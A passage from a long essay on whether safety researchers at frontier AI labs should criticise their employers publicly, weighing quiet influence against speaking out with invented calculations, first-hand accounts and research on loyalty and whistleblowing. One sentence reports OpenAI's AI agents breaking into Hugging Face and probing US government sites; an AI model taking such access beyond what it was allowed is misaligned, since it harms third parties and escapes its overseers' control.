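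They disagreed most sharply about a lab that penalizes such remarks. Soares imagined a researcher mentioning in passing on a podcast that the race is crazy and the world would do better to stop. If the company then barred her from talking about her research in public, he would doubt that she could achieve much by staying. He suggested contesting the first warning, so that senior people would have to decide what the company's policy was. Nanda thought Soares was reading too much into the ordinary caution of a large company's press office.

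Soares argues persuasively that an employee whose influence would vanish after one polite remark probably never had much. But an employee could also lose only part of her influence. An executive might keep taking her advice about safety tests but stop inviting her to discuss strategy. Nanda worried about losses of this kind, and no one has measured how large they are.

Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, said he used to agree with Nanda but had changed his mind. He had come to think fear of bad publicity works through a herd mentality, in which few people object to a statement because of their own beliefs and nearly everyone watches what others seem to object to. He thought trying to gain influence quietly does little to change this in the long term and may even strengthen the taboo on speaking honestly. He remembered a vague fear of talking publicly at OpenAI and, to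 a lesser extent, at DeepMind, but looking back, he often couldn't identify anything concrete worth fearing. Even when he was roughly indifferent about leaving OpenAI, he was scared of doing something that might get him fired.

This is one person's memory, and fears often seem smaller afterwards. OpenAI's staff also had at least one concrete thing to fear in those years, the exit agreement that put their vested equity at risk. But a wish to keep influence can't easily explain Ngo's fear, because he hardly minded leaving, and leaving would have ended his influence anyway. An employee with the same vague fear could wrongly believe they were staying quiet to keep their influence.

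Ngo suggested looking for statements that the company could not punish without obviously behaving unjustly. An employee who makes such a statement either keeps her job or exposes the company. This is good advice for someone who can afford to lose the job, but it doesn't help with the slower loss of trust that Nanda described.

Ngo also cited Washington, where he said the strategy of quiet influence had been overtaken by a shift in opinion after ChatGPT's release. Another participant objected that people had changed their minds because they could see for themselves what AI could do. That seems right, and it makes the episode poor evidence that a few outspoken individuals can change opinion.

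An Anthropic researcher who works on making models more capable said during the same debate that a global moratorium would be a substantial improvement. The researcher thought it valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, and so largely accepted the safer-lab premise. They regularly said such things to colleagues and hadn't suffered socially for it, though they wouldn't expect the same at other labs. Anthropic employees could apparently call the whole race reckless without losing much, but we can't infer from this what would happen to someone who publicly called one of the company's own decisions reckless.

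### Speaking now or later

Thomson's officials were saving their influence for a later issue. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely they are to speak when it arrives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee who complains publicly today has a 10 percent chance of winning a change worth 10 units, so speaking now is worth 1 unit by itself. A later issue will be worth 50 units. Keeping quiet now would give her a 10 percent chance of winning that one if she speaks up then. If she has already spoken, managers will trust her less and the chance will be 6 percent.

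Let r be the chance that she really does speak when the later issue arrives. Then

value of waiting = r × 0.10 × 50 = 5r

value of speaking now = 1 + r × 0.06 × 50 = 1 + 3r

Waiting is better only if 5r is greater than 1 + 3r, which means that r has to be greater than one half.

The value of r is easy to overestimate. She has to still be at the company, recognize the issue as the one she was waiting for, and actually speak up. If the chances of these are 80, 80 and 75 percent, r is 48 percent and she should speak now.

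The answer also depends on how much influence she loses by speaking:

| If she speaks now | Value added by speaking now | Later chance of winning | Waiting pays if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers trust her less | 1 | 6% | 50% |
| The company fires her | 1 | 0% | 20% |
| Managers barely react | 1 | 9% | never |
| A memo would have done most of the work | 0.2 | 6% | 10% |

If managers barely react, waiting isn't worthwhile even when she is certain to speak later, because she would give up 1 unit today to protect half a unit. Waiting can be worthwhile only if speaking now lowers her later chance by more than 2 percentage points.

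The last row shows the strongest case for Nanda's position. If a memo that doesn't hurt her standing with managers already has an 8 percent chance of winning today's issue, going public adds only 0.2 units, and she can reasonably keep her complaint internal unless she is very unlikely to speak later. But this argument depends on her writing the memo, so it doesn't support an employee who avoids public criticism and doesn't write one.

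Promotion can make waiting look even better. If a few quiet years would make her senior enough to have a 20 percent chance on the later issue, she should wait as long as r is above about 14 percent. Many ambitious people probably think this way. But Thomson noticed that some of the most senior officials, rich and famous men whose place in history was secure, also kept silent for fear of losing their connection with power. Becoming more senior may raise an employee's chance of winning without making her more likely to speak.

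The calculation assumes that r is the same whether or not she speaks now, but speaking now could raise or lower it. Someone who has spoken once and survived may find it easier the next time. If speaking now made her certain to speak again, waiting would be better only if r were above 80 percent. But a very unpleasant experience could stop her from ever speaking again, and the threshold would then be 20 percent.

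In practice, when the later issue arrives, there is usually another behind it that looks even more important. Suppose each postponement reduces the chance that she will ever speak to 80 percent of what it was. After three postponements the chance is 51 percent, and after four it is 41 percent. Each time, she could truthfully tell herself that she had an 80 percent chance of speaking on the next occasion, yet after four postponements she will probably never speak. The chance could fall because she would have to explain why she hadn't objected earlier, and because she might by then have more shares and more friends at the company.

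Waiting makes more sense when the later issue is definite, such as the planned release of a particular model, than when it is something bigger that may come up. An employee could also raise r by writing down in advance what would make her speak and giving the note to someone who will remind her. The 2025 essay suggested that people about to join a lab imagine learning that they had ended up getting along with everyone and pushing less than they had planned, and ask themselves how surprised they would be. Anyone who wouldn't be very surprised already thinks r is low.

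### Attempts to change a lab from inside

The best-known attempts took place at OpenAI. Jan Leike co-led its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", according to Fortune (2025). He had kept the dispute mostly out of public view, but he didn't get the priorities he wanted. He may have won smaller arguments that nobody has described. He joined Anthropic the same month, so criticizing one lab in public evidently didn't stop him from gaining influence at another.

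Leike's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had more formal power than any ordinary employee because he sat on the board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The directors explained very little, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Five days later, the board reinstated Altman under pressure from employees and investors. According to Fortune, the company faced questions about the episode for months. The reinstatement was the clearest case of employees reversing a decision at a frontier lab, though they weren't acting for the sake of safety, and they succeeded by making their threat public. The directors might have lost even if they had explained themselves fully, but keeping their reasons private didn't help them.

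Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also worked on the Superalignment team, raised his concerns in an internal memo. In his account, which Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*, he warned that OpenAI's security was too weak and later shared the memo with members of the board. The company reprimanded him, he says, and eventually fired him. OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was a leak. If his account is accurate, employees who criticize a lab internally also risk serious consequences, especially when they go over their managers' heads. Nanda thought the dismissal had gone badly for OpenAI and hoped the company had learned from it.

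Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and resigned in November 2024. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quotes his message to colleagues, in which he said he had gradually realized how much harder it is to contribute to the part of the company's mission about making AI "go well". He later wrote that he left partly because he didn't trust the leadership, and that bad safety policies had not been a significant reason. If they had been, he said, he would have made specific objections internally before leaving. His resignation therefore doesn't show whether such objections would have worked.

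Other safety researchers had left before him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for all of them but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) and wasn't ready "to handle all that entails". If so, many of the people with the most reason to use their inside influence had concluded they could do better elsewhere. This suggests that inside influence wasn't worth much at OpenAI in 2024. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic, where the chief executive shares more of his safety staff's fears.

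The known successes are mostly technical. Fortune also notes that researchers working on the safety of future systems have produced some of the most effective ways of controlling present ones, such as keeping chatbots from giving instructions for bioweapons. Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" for making AI systems safe on a technical level. Adding safety features to Google's Gemini models means working around hundreds of constraints, and changing one can affect others unpredictably. An outsider could hardly do this work. Shah is judging the importance of his own job, but much of what safety staff achieve plausibly comes from being inside the company to do the engineering.

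Working inside a lab can also help a researcher train other people. Wiblin reports that Nanda has mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom now work at major AI companies. They would keep what they learned from him even if he fell out with Google's press office.

Companies often want technical safety work anyway, because a chatbot that insults customers or helps terrorists is bad for business. Their support for it is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond if safety staff asked for something expensive, such as a long delay. Safety staff also need access to the models to do the work, which is a good reason to stay at the lab, but it justifies silence only if managers would take access away from people who speak out.

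Scott Aaronson's time at OpenAI falls somewhere in between. Aaronson, a computer scientist, was on a two-year leave there to work on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a chatbot's text so that others can tell where it came from. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that he would probably spend his last months there trying to get it deployed. After a long delay, interest had recently spiked inside OpenAI and other companies, and among legislators in the United States and Europe. His post describes a plan, so it isn't evidence that he succeeded, but it suggests that an insider's project can benefit when people outside start asking for it.

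Outside attention also played a part in two reversals. OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit terms after the practice became public, and Anthropic promised to revise its draft federal bill after the text was leaked to the press. We don't know how many employees had already objected privately in either case, or whether they would eventually have succeeded. But there doesn't seem to be an equally well-documented case in which safety staff got a frontier lab to give up something it badly wanted through private criticism alone.

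This comparison is unfair to quiet influence, because its successes are hard to see. Suppose there have been 20 private attempts to change a lab's decisions and half of them worked. An employee who has won an argument has little reason to publicize it, so perhaps one success in ten becomes known. Failures lead to resignations and angry posts, so perhaps half of them do. Outsiders would then hear of one success and five failures, although the method worked half the time. (These figures are invented too.)

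If employees' private objections contributed to any of the delays that Clark and Amodei have mentioned, Anthropic could describe how without naming the employees or revealing technical details. That account would be better evidence for inside influence than anything now available.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI thinks the strategy has been tried for long enough. Leahy and Gabe argue that safety advocates who hid their views gained influence for themselves while the time left before AGI kept shrinking. They point out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have ties to the AI safety community, and they call concealing one's views to gain power "lying for personal gain". That charge is too harsh for an employee who only declines to comment on her company. They also can't show that more outspoken people would have slowed AI down. But they are right to ask what this influence has achieved, and the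 people who have it haven't given a detailed public answer.

Hubinger, Marks and Benton publicly backed parts of Coxon's warning, and what happened to them afterward is the best test so far of whether speaking out reduces influence at Anthropic. No reprisal is known, but they could still have gradually lost trust, as Nanda feared, because executives can consult someone less without changing his job title. The three would be in a position to notice that, and none is known to have reported it.

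## How loyalty to a mission becomes loyalty to a company

An employee who stays quiet to protect her lab, or to keep her influence there, usually believes she is doing it for the mission. Someone loyal to a mission wants a particular outcome, such as people surviving the arrival of advanced AI, and values a company only as far as it helps bring that about. Someone loyal to a company wants the company itself to succeed. The two are hard to tell apart from day to day, because both work long hours, defend the company's good decisions and turn down offers from its rivals. But when the company does something that sets the mission back, the person loyal to the mission has a reason to criticize it, which grows stronger the more she cares about the mission, while the person loyal to the company has a reason to look for excuses.

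In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI before it did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. An employee loyal to the mission rather than the company would want OpenAI to keep that promise, even though it would mean losing the race to build AGI.

The two loyalties also diverge when a rival does something good. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter supporting their competitor. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). Their motives may have varied, but they weren't trying to win customers for their own employers.

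### When being ahead becomes part of the mission

The two loyalties can merge through a series of reasonable steps. An employee wants AI to go well. She comes to believe that her lab is more careful than the others, and concludes that AI is more likely to go well if her lab stays ahead. The lab needs revenue, computing power, recruits and a good reputation to stay ahead, so these now matter for safety too. Eventually, almost anything that hurts the company also seems to hurt the mission, and she can protect the company with a clear conscience.

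Amodei has talked about Anthropic becoming "the pre-eminent company" so that it can "pull the ecosystem along with us", according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. The same reasoning is behind the remark that nobody can do safety from second place. A former employee told The Washington Post that many staff believe they are building AI to benefit all humanity, and so think it "responsible" for the company "to acquire more power", according to The Week's *Anthropic*. This is one person's impression of a large workforce.

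None of these steps is a mistake by itself, but the problem starts if she stops checking whether her lab is more careful. She reached that belief by looking at evidence, and new evidence should be able to change it. But her job, her friendships and her idea of herself as a good person now depend on that belief.

The mission also helps the company commercially. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that Anthropic's filing for investors listed its "core advantages" and said that its mission helps it attract and keep leading researchers and engineers. If that is right, an employee who publicly doubts that Anthropic still serves its mission is damaging one of the things that keep it ahead and, by the reasoning above, damaging safety too. To someone who accepts all of this, the criticism most relevant to the mission will also seem the most dangerous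 to it.

Employees can similarly come to see their financial stake in the company as part of its mission. When Ivan Vendrov was about to join Anthropic in 2022, a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. He agreed, though he wasn't quite sure whether the job depended on it. An employee who has made such a pledge can tell herself that a higher share price will mostly benefit other people.

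In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) also describes how he came to set aside his judgment. When he joined, the company had about forty people in its office, and he expected to help decide how its models could do the most good. He found that it had mostly settled on uses such as automating customer support, which would bring in revenue to train bigger models. He also doubted that its alignment research would work on much more capable systems. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he couldn't win the arguments. "I swallow my doubts," he writes. When a friend told him in December that he was obviously unhappy, he concluded that he should work harder and find stronger evidence.

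Nobody in this account told Vendrov to be quiet. When he lost arguments to clever people, he took it as a sign that they were right. That is often sensible, but less so when forty people have joined a company because they believe in its plan and the doubter is new and junior. He will lose most arguments about the plan even if it is a bad one. Vendrov warns that he was there for only a few months, is writing from memory, and remembers the emotional moments best. The company he describes was also less than a hundredth of Anthropic's present size.

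### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh thinks his loyalty to the mission became loyalty to the company, and he has given the fullest first-hand account of such a change. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to operate computers, and came to lead a team that builds tools for the company's researchers. He left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". He dated the letter 26 November, a week after Anthropic went public, and updated it on 1 December.

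Zarkesh thinks the founders' premise was sincere, that the company selects for altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he worries that the premise makes it easier to justify compromising on safety, because anyone who expects Anthropic to do more good than its competitors has "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". He was gradually disturbed by how good a reason people seemed to need before the company would risk falling behind.

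He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. Then it meant to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually, he says, it came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. He sees the same pattern in the loosening of the Responsible Scaling Policy and in a reversal over zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI company doesn't store what its customers send. Anthropic had decided to end the arrangement and then changed its mind.

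Calvin and others had already made most of these complaints. Zarkesh adds an explanation of why people inside the company might underrate them. Much of Anthropic's justification for advancing the frontier of AI is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. That justification weakens as its competitors look more trustworthy, so the company has what he calls "an institutional incentive to maintain a pessimistic view" of their intentions, especially Altman's.

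A small calculation shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if Anthropic leads and 14 percent if a rival does. Suppose also that competing hard enough to keep Anthropic in front speeds up the whole field and adds 2 points. The benefit of keeping it in front is then

14 − 10 − 2 = 2 points

Now an employee learns that the rival has become more careful, and lowers her estimate of the risk under its leadership to 11 percent. The sum becomes

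11 − 10 − 2 = −1 point

If an employee who joined Anthropic because she thought it was the safer developer comes to think another company is even slightly safer, she has to conclude that her work makes a catastrophe more likely, even though nothing about Anthropic has changed. Most people would want very good evidence before accepting that they had been doing harm.

Zarkesh says he felt this pressure himself. For people whose identity is rooted in altruism, he writes, the thought that their work may be harmful is "extraordinarily uncomfortable". He found that thought harder to dismiss as Anthropic's competitors came to share more of its concerns. Although he was already questioning the company while he worked there, he saw how much of his own thinking was motivated reasoning only after he left. He had described its culture as a hive mind while he was an employee, according to IT之家's *Anthropic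 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a report from a Chinese technology site. But he hadn't noticed then that the company's distrust might be turning its most important partners into enemies. He now calls his old attitude to Altman "far too cynical", as EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports.

Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's recent release of figures for the perplexity of its base models over time. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI suggested using them to measure progress and help pace the frontier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure means a more capable model. Labs guard these numbers closely, and Zarkesh calls their release "a true olive branch", made without any assurance that competitors would do the same. He complained that Amodei gave it a single dismissive sentence in his essay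 of 30 November. "When you have alienated the people you are trying to influence," he wrote, "it is difficult to lead them by example."

When a rival lab gives up valuable information for the sake of safety, an employee's reaction is a good test of whether they are loyal to the mission or to the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". If so, the rival's move is evidence that the strategy works, and an employee loyal to the mission should be delighted. But the move also threatens Anthropic's competitive position, and an employee loyal to the company will look for something wrong with it.

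Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may expect a rule based on perplexity to suit OpenAI better than its competitors. He also concedes that perplexity is a rough guide to danger, because it leaves out how well a model is aligned and what later training and safety filters do. He expects "perfectly reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism", and fears that even Anthropic may find it hard to separate those arguments from its wish to stay ahead.

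### Whether the distrust was deserved

Anthropic employees can have a motive to distrust OpenAI and still be right to distrust it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and other OpenAI agents probed American government sites that summer, so an Anthropic employee didn't have to be biased to doubt that OpenAI was careful. Zarkesh told his former colleagues that he understood the history behind their distrust. He had been frightened himself when he worked at Anthropic, because OpenAI seemed to him to take some risks too lightly.

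Rivals' statements are also weaker evidence than their actions. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence should become compared with people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. OpenAI gives up little by supporting limits until somebody sets them. Publishing the perplexity figures gave competitors something they could use at once, so it is a better reason to revise one's opinion of the company.

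Zarkesh changed his mind during hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He presents this as getting away from colleagues who shared his biases, but his new acquaintances will have biases too. He describes few specific meetings or decisions, so readers can't check how high Anthropic's bar for accepting the risk of falling behind was. He praises the company for bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. It committed to the outside evaluators in September and announced the delay in November, after he had left, so it may now accept the risk of falling behind more readily than he remembers.

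He is a better witness to his own reasoning, since few people volunteer that they misjudged others in order to feel comfortable about their jobs. No current Anthropic employee appears to have replied to him in public. In the most useful reply, an employee would say what OpenAI would have to do before they wanted it to win. Someone who can't think of anything has probably stopped treating the claim that Anthropic is the safer lab as a question of fact.

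In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton wrote on 11 September that he had left two weeks earlier and would join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. He had already resigned when he called Coxon's account broadly accurate, so his agreement isn't evidence of what current staff can safely say. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack "partly" through luck. At METR he doesn't need any lab to win, so he can make these criticisms of any of them without weakening his own employer.

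### The OpenAI revolt of 2023

The largest display of loyalty at any frontier lab was the staff revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. The board had dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a non-profit whose stated duty was to humanity, and its outside directors held no shares. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, also signed.

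According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors could have been right, since a mission to benefit humanity doesn't necessarily require any particular company. The staff took the remark as evidence that the directors were unfit to run OpenAI. But they also appealed to the mission, saying they couldn't work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Many of them must have thought the mission had no future without the company.

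OpenAI's employees had other reasons to want the company to survive. It had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued it at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in a 2024 podcast interview that staff had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's immediate return or the company's destruction, and that people were afraid to go against him. Once most of an office has signed a letter, the rest feel pressure to sign too, so the number of signatures probably overstates how many employees would have threatened to leave on their own.

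The board gave staff hardly any facts to weigh, so it would be unfair to say that 700 people chose their company over safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, also concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But the staff didn't wait for the facts before treating an unexplained threat to the company as plainly a threat to the mission, which is what one would expect once the two loyalties had merged.

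### Josh Achiam's criticism of OpenAI

In October 2025 another OpenAI employee, head of mission alignment Josh Achiam, appealed to the mission to criticize the company. Nathan Calvin, who would list Anthropic's failings a year later, had announced that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding private messages, including some about the California safety law SB 53. OpenAI, which was fighting Musk in court, said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Achiam responded on X, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that "this doesn't seem great". He wrote that OpenAI must not do things that would make it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", because it had a duty to all of humanity.

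Hubinger and Marks did not make this kind of statement about Anthropic. Achiam criticized a particular decision under his own name while working at OpenAI. He was also plainly attached to the company, and said he wouldn't have been there if it lacked a sincere commitment to good. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. In February 2026 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had disbanded the small mission alignment team and made Achiam its chief futurist. No public evidence connects the change to his post.

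OpenAI's subpoena of a small non-profit made it fairly easy to separate loyalty to the mission from loyalty to the company. The subpoena did nothing for OpenAI's technical lead, so nobody could argue that criticizing it would let a more dangerous lab win. In 2023, by contrast, staff had believed that the company itself might disappear within days. A critic who points to a failing unrelated to the race will meet much less resistance from loyal colleagues, and perhaps from herself, than one who says the company is moving too fast.

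### Hirschman's theory of loyalty

Achiam behaved as Albert Hirschman would have predicted. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that loyalty delays exit and strengthens voice. Someone with no attachment to a declining organization leaves for a better one, while a loyal member stays and tries to fix it. Her threat to leave is also stronger, because managers know she wouldn't leave lightly. Hirschman thought loyalty was most useful when members could easily move to a similar organization, which is also when it looks least rational. Without it, the people best able to demand improvements would be the first to go. Employees of frontier labs are in this position, since the labs constantly hire from one another.

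On Hirschman's theory, Anthropic's most loyal staff should complain the most. They may well do so, because what he called "voice" included everything from petitioning a manager to stirring up public opinion. An employee who writes angry memos but never speaks to a journalist is a good example of the loyal member he described.

Hirschman also saw how loyalty could fail to produce voice. A member who doesn't notice the decline has nothing to complain about, and he suspected that people who had paid a high price to join would be slower to notice it. He drew on an experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959), in which 63 college women joined a discussion group. Those who first had to go through a severely embarrassing initiation rated a deliberately dull discussion more highly than the others did. A recruit who has pledged most of her shares and turned down other offers has also paid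 to get in. (She may simply have chosen well, of course.)

His other exception concerns organizations whose output affects everybody. A customer can escape a bad car by not buying it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. Hirschman wrote that if the harm might become intolerable, a member can grow more convinced that she has to stay to prevent the worst, and leaving gets harder the longer she delays. He was thinking of officials like Thomson's dissenters. An AI researcher who expects a catastrophe is in the same position, since leaving the lab won't protect her from what it builds.

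### Research on loyalty and dissent

Later studies seem to contradict one another about whether loyal people speak up, partly because they define loyalty differently. In a well-known extension of Hirschman's scheme, Caryl Rusbult and colleagues (1988) used loyalty to mean waiting patiently for conditions to improve, which makes loyal employees quiet by definition.

*The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five studies of people's willingness to report wrongdoing. In the first, people who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report. In the next two, both experiments, participants whom the researchers led to endorse fairness became more willing to report than those led to endorse loyalty. In the fourth, people recalled real decisions. The researchers described one comparison in The New York Times, between 74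 people who wrote about reporting something unethical and 61 who wrote about keeping quiet. The first group used ten times as many words about fairness and justice, and the second used twice as many about loyalty. In the last study, an experiment in an online marketplace, participants led to endorse fairness blew the whistle more than those led to endorse loyalty.

The experiments are better evidence than people's recollections of why they kept quiet, because people may remember their motives as better than they were. But the experiments set loyalty to the wrongdoer against fairness to everyone else. An employee who thinks her lab protects humanity may feel that both are reasons to stay quiet.

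Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, asked working people whether they would do wrong to benefit their employer, for example by concealing damaging information from the public. In two field studies, employees who identified strongly with the organization were more willing to do such things, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favors. An employee who feels that a lab gave her a career, a fortune and a purpose might be especially inclined to return the favor by keeping quiet, though declining to publish a criticism is much milder than most of the acts on the questionnaire.

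Competition appears to make this worse. Chen, Chen and Sheldon (2016), in *Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win*, ran three studies in China and the United States. People who identified strongly with their organization were more willing to do wrong for it, apparently because they found ways to excuse it to themselves, which psychologists call moral disengagement. In the second study, a survey, the link was stronger among employees who thought their industry was more competitive. The third study found similar results using a written scenario. Few industries are as competitive as frontier AI, and employees of a lab seen as safer can easily excuse wrongdoing by telling themselves that a less careful company would have done it anyway.

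Loyalty to a group can lead people to dissent from it. The psychologist Dominic Packer proposed that people who identify strongly with a group follow its norms until they think the norms are harming it, and then object because they care about the group. *Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) tested this by having some students think about how a norm might harm the group and others about how it might harm individuals. Strong identifiers were more willing to disagree than weak ones when they had thought about harm to the group.

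These results are consistent because in each case loyal people leaned toward whatever seemed to help the group. Waytz and colleagues asked about exposing wrongdoers, which hurts them. The questionnaire used by Umphress and colleagues stated that the misconduct would help the organization. Packer and Chasteen drew attention to damage that dissent might repair. This suggests that a strongly loyal employee at Anthropic will speak up if she thinks criticism will fix the company, and stay quiet if she thinks it will put OpenAI ahead. Greater loyalty would strengthen either tendency but would not help her judge which belief is true.

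If loyalty to the company has replaced loyalty to the mission, staff will be frank about problems that threaten Anthropic itself, such as weak security, and more reserved about problems that harm outsiders. If they are still loyal to the mission, the harm to outsiders should bother them at least as much. Anyone with access to a lab's internal message boards could check this prediction.

Research on charities comes closest to the case of a lab whose staff regard it as good. *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior*, by Isabel de Bruin Cardoso and colleagues, uses interviews to develop the idea of an "NGO halo effect". Staff who are sure of their organization's goodness may let a noble cause excuse bad conduct, assume their own moral judgment is better than outsiders', or fail to imagine that such good colleagues could do wrong. Interviews can show how this happens, but they can't measure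 how common it is. Anthropic's staff are also more likely than a popular charity's to be reminded that they might be wrong, because the company has investors, customers and many hostile critics. Even so, the assumption of better moral judgment is close to what Zarkesh describes.

### Whether anyone owes a company loyalty

The business ethicist Ronald Duska's work implies that Zarkesh's colleagues misunderstood what a company is. In *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty* (1985), he argued that loyalty belongs to relationships in which people make sacrifices for one another without expecting a reward, as in a family. A company, in his view, exists to make a profit. It pays for work and will drop an employee when she stops being useful, so she owes it an honest day's work but no loyalty, and whistleblowing is therefore not disloyal.

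Duska argued that employees don't owe a company loyalty because it is an instrument for making profit. The argument also applies to Anthropic, even though it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. A company meant to make AI safe is still an instrument, and someone who cares about safety should be ready to change instruments. Duska never denied that people can owe loyalty to one another, and much of what staff call loyalty to a lab may be affection for their colleagues.

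Robert Larmer replied to Duska in 1992 that employees can be loyal to a company, and that whistleblowing can express this loyalty. Being loyal to a friend doesn't mean doing whatever he asks, since it can be in his interest to be stopped. Similarly, an employee who exposes wrongdoing may be serving the company's real interests. This argument is attractive to a critic who still loves the company, but it won't settle a dispute at Anthropic, where critics and defenders of the company's conduct each claim to know what is good for it.

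*Whistle Blowing and Rational Loyalty* (Vandekerckhove and Commers, 2004) proposes that employees owe loyalty to an organization's publicly declared mission, values and code of conduct, not to its managers or its success. An employee who reports a breach of those declarations is therefore loyal by definition. The proposal works well for Achiam, who held OpenAI to its stated duty to humanity. It works less well when a company rewrites its declarations. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because it promised to delay dangerous development can't use the company's documents to decide whether she is loyal to that promise or to the February 2026 version, and has to decide for herself.

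In a 2005 article on patriotism, the philosopher Simon Keller argued that patriots usually say they love their country for its virtues but would go on loving it anyway, so they have a motive to keep believing in those virtues whatever the evidence. He called this bad faith. A person who loves her brother has less of this problem, because she never claimed to love him for being better than other people's brothers. Lab employees do make such a claim when they say they work at Anthropic because it is more careful than OpenAI. If they have also become attached to the company for its own sake, they will find it hard to notice when that stops being true.

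## What outsiders can learn when insiders hold back

If employees can overlook their own lab's decline, outsiders have to rely on the ones who notice it and speak up. Regulators, journalists and recruits don't attend the meetings where a lab decides to skip a test, so they often judge the lab by whether anyone who was there complains. The less willing staff are to complain when something is wrong, the less outsiders can learn from a lack of complaints.

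### A lab with no critics

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be behaving well or badly. All the numbers in these examples are invented. If staff speak freely, public criticism appears 80 percent of the time when the lab is behaving badly and 20 percent of the time when it is behaving well. The second figure isn't zero because well-run companies have unhappy employees too.

Imagine 200 such labs, 100 of each kind. Critics appear at 80 of the badly behaved labs and 20 of the well-behaved ones. That leaves 100 labs without critics, 20 of which are behaving badly. An outsider who finds no criticism should therefore lower the probability of bad behavior from 50 percent to 20 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

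P(bad | silence) = P(silence | bad) × P(bad) / P(silence) = 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 20%

Now suppose that loyalty silences three quarters of the critics. Criticism appears at 20 of the badly behaved labs and 5 of the well-behaved ones, which leaves 175 labs without critics. Of these, 80 are behaving badly:

0.8 × 0.5 / 0.875 = 46%

The outsider began with a 50 percent probability that the lab was behaving badly and has learned almost nothing from the silence. But when criticism does appear, it comes from a badly behaved lab in 20 cases out of 25, so it still raises that probability to 80 percent. A lack of support from colleagues is a poor reason to dismiss a lone critic at a lab where most critics keep quiet, though it would be a fair reason to question him if staff spoke freely.

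Waiting longer doesn't help much. If the chance of criticism is independent from year to year, about eight years without criticism at the loyal lab would reassure an outsider as much as one such year at the open lab, and Anthropic is only about five years old.

The example assumes that loyalty silences the same share of critics whether the lab behaves well or badly, which may be wrong. Staff might hold back minor complaints and publish serious ones, so that loyalty would silence most critics at a well-behaved lab and a smaller share at a badly behaved one. Or they might keep quiet about the worst failings, since those would embarrass the lab most.

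| What loyalty does | Criticism appears if the lab is behaving badly / well | Probability of bad behavior after criticism | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% / 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Silences three quarters of critics everywhere | 20% / 5% | 80% | 46% |
| Silences half at a bad lab, nine tenths at a good one | 40% / 2% | 95% | 38% |
| Silences nine tenths at a bad lab, half at a good one | 8% / 10% | 44% | 51% |

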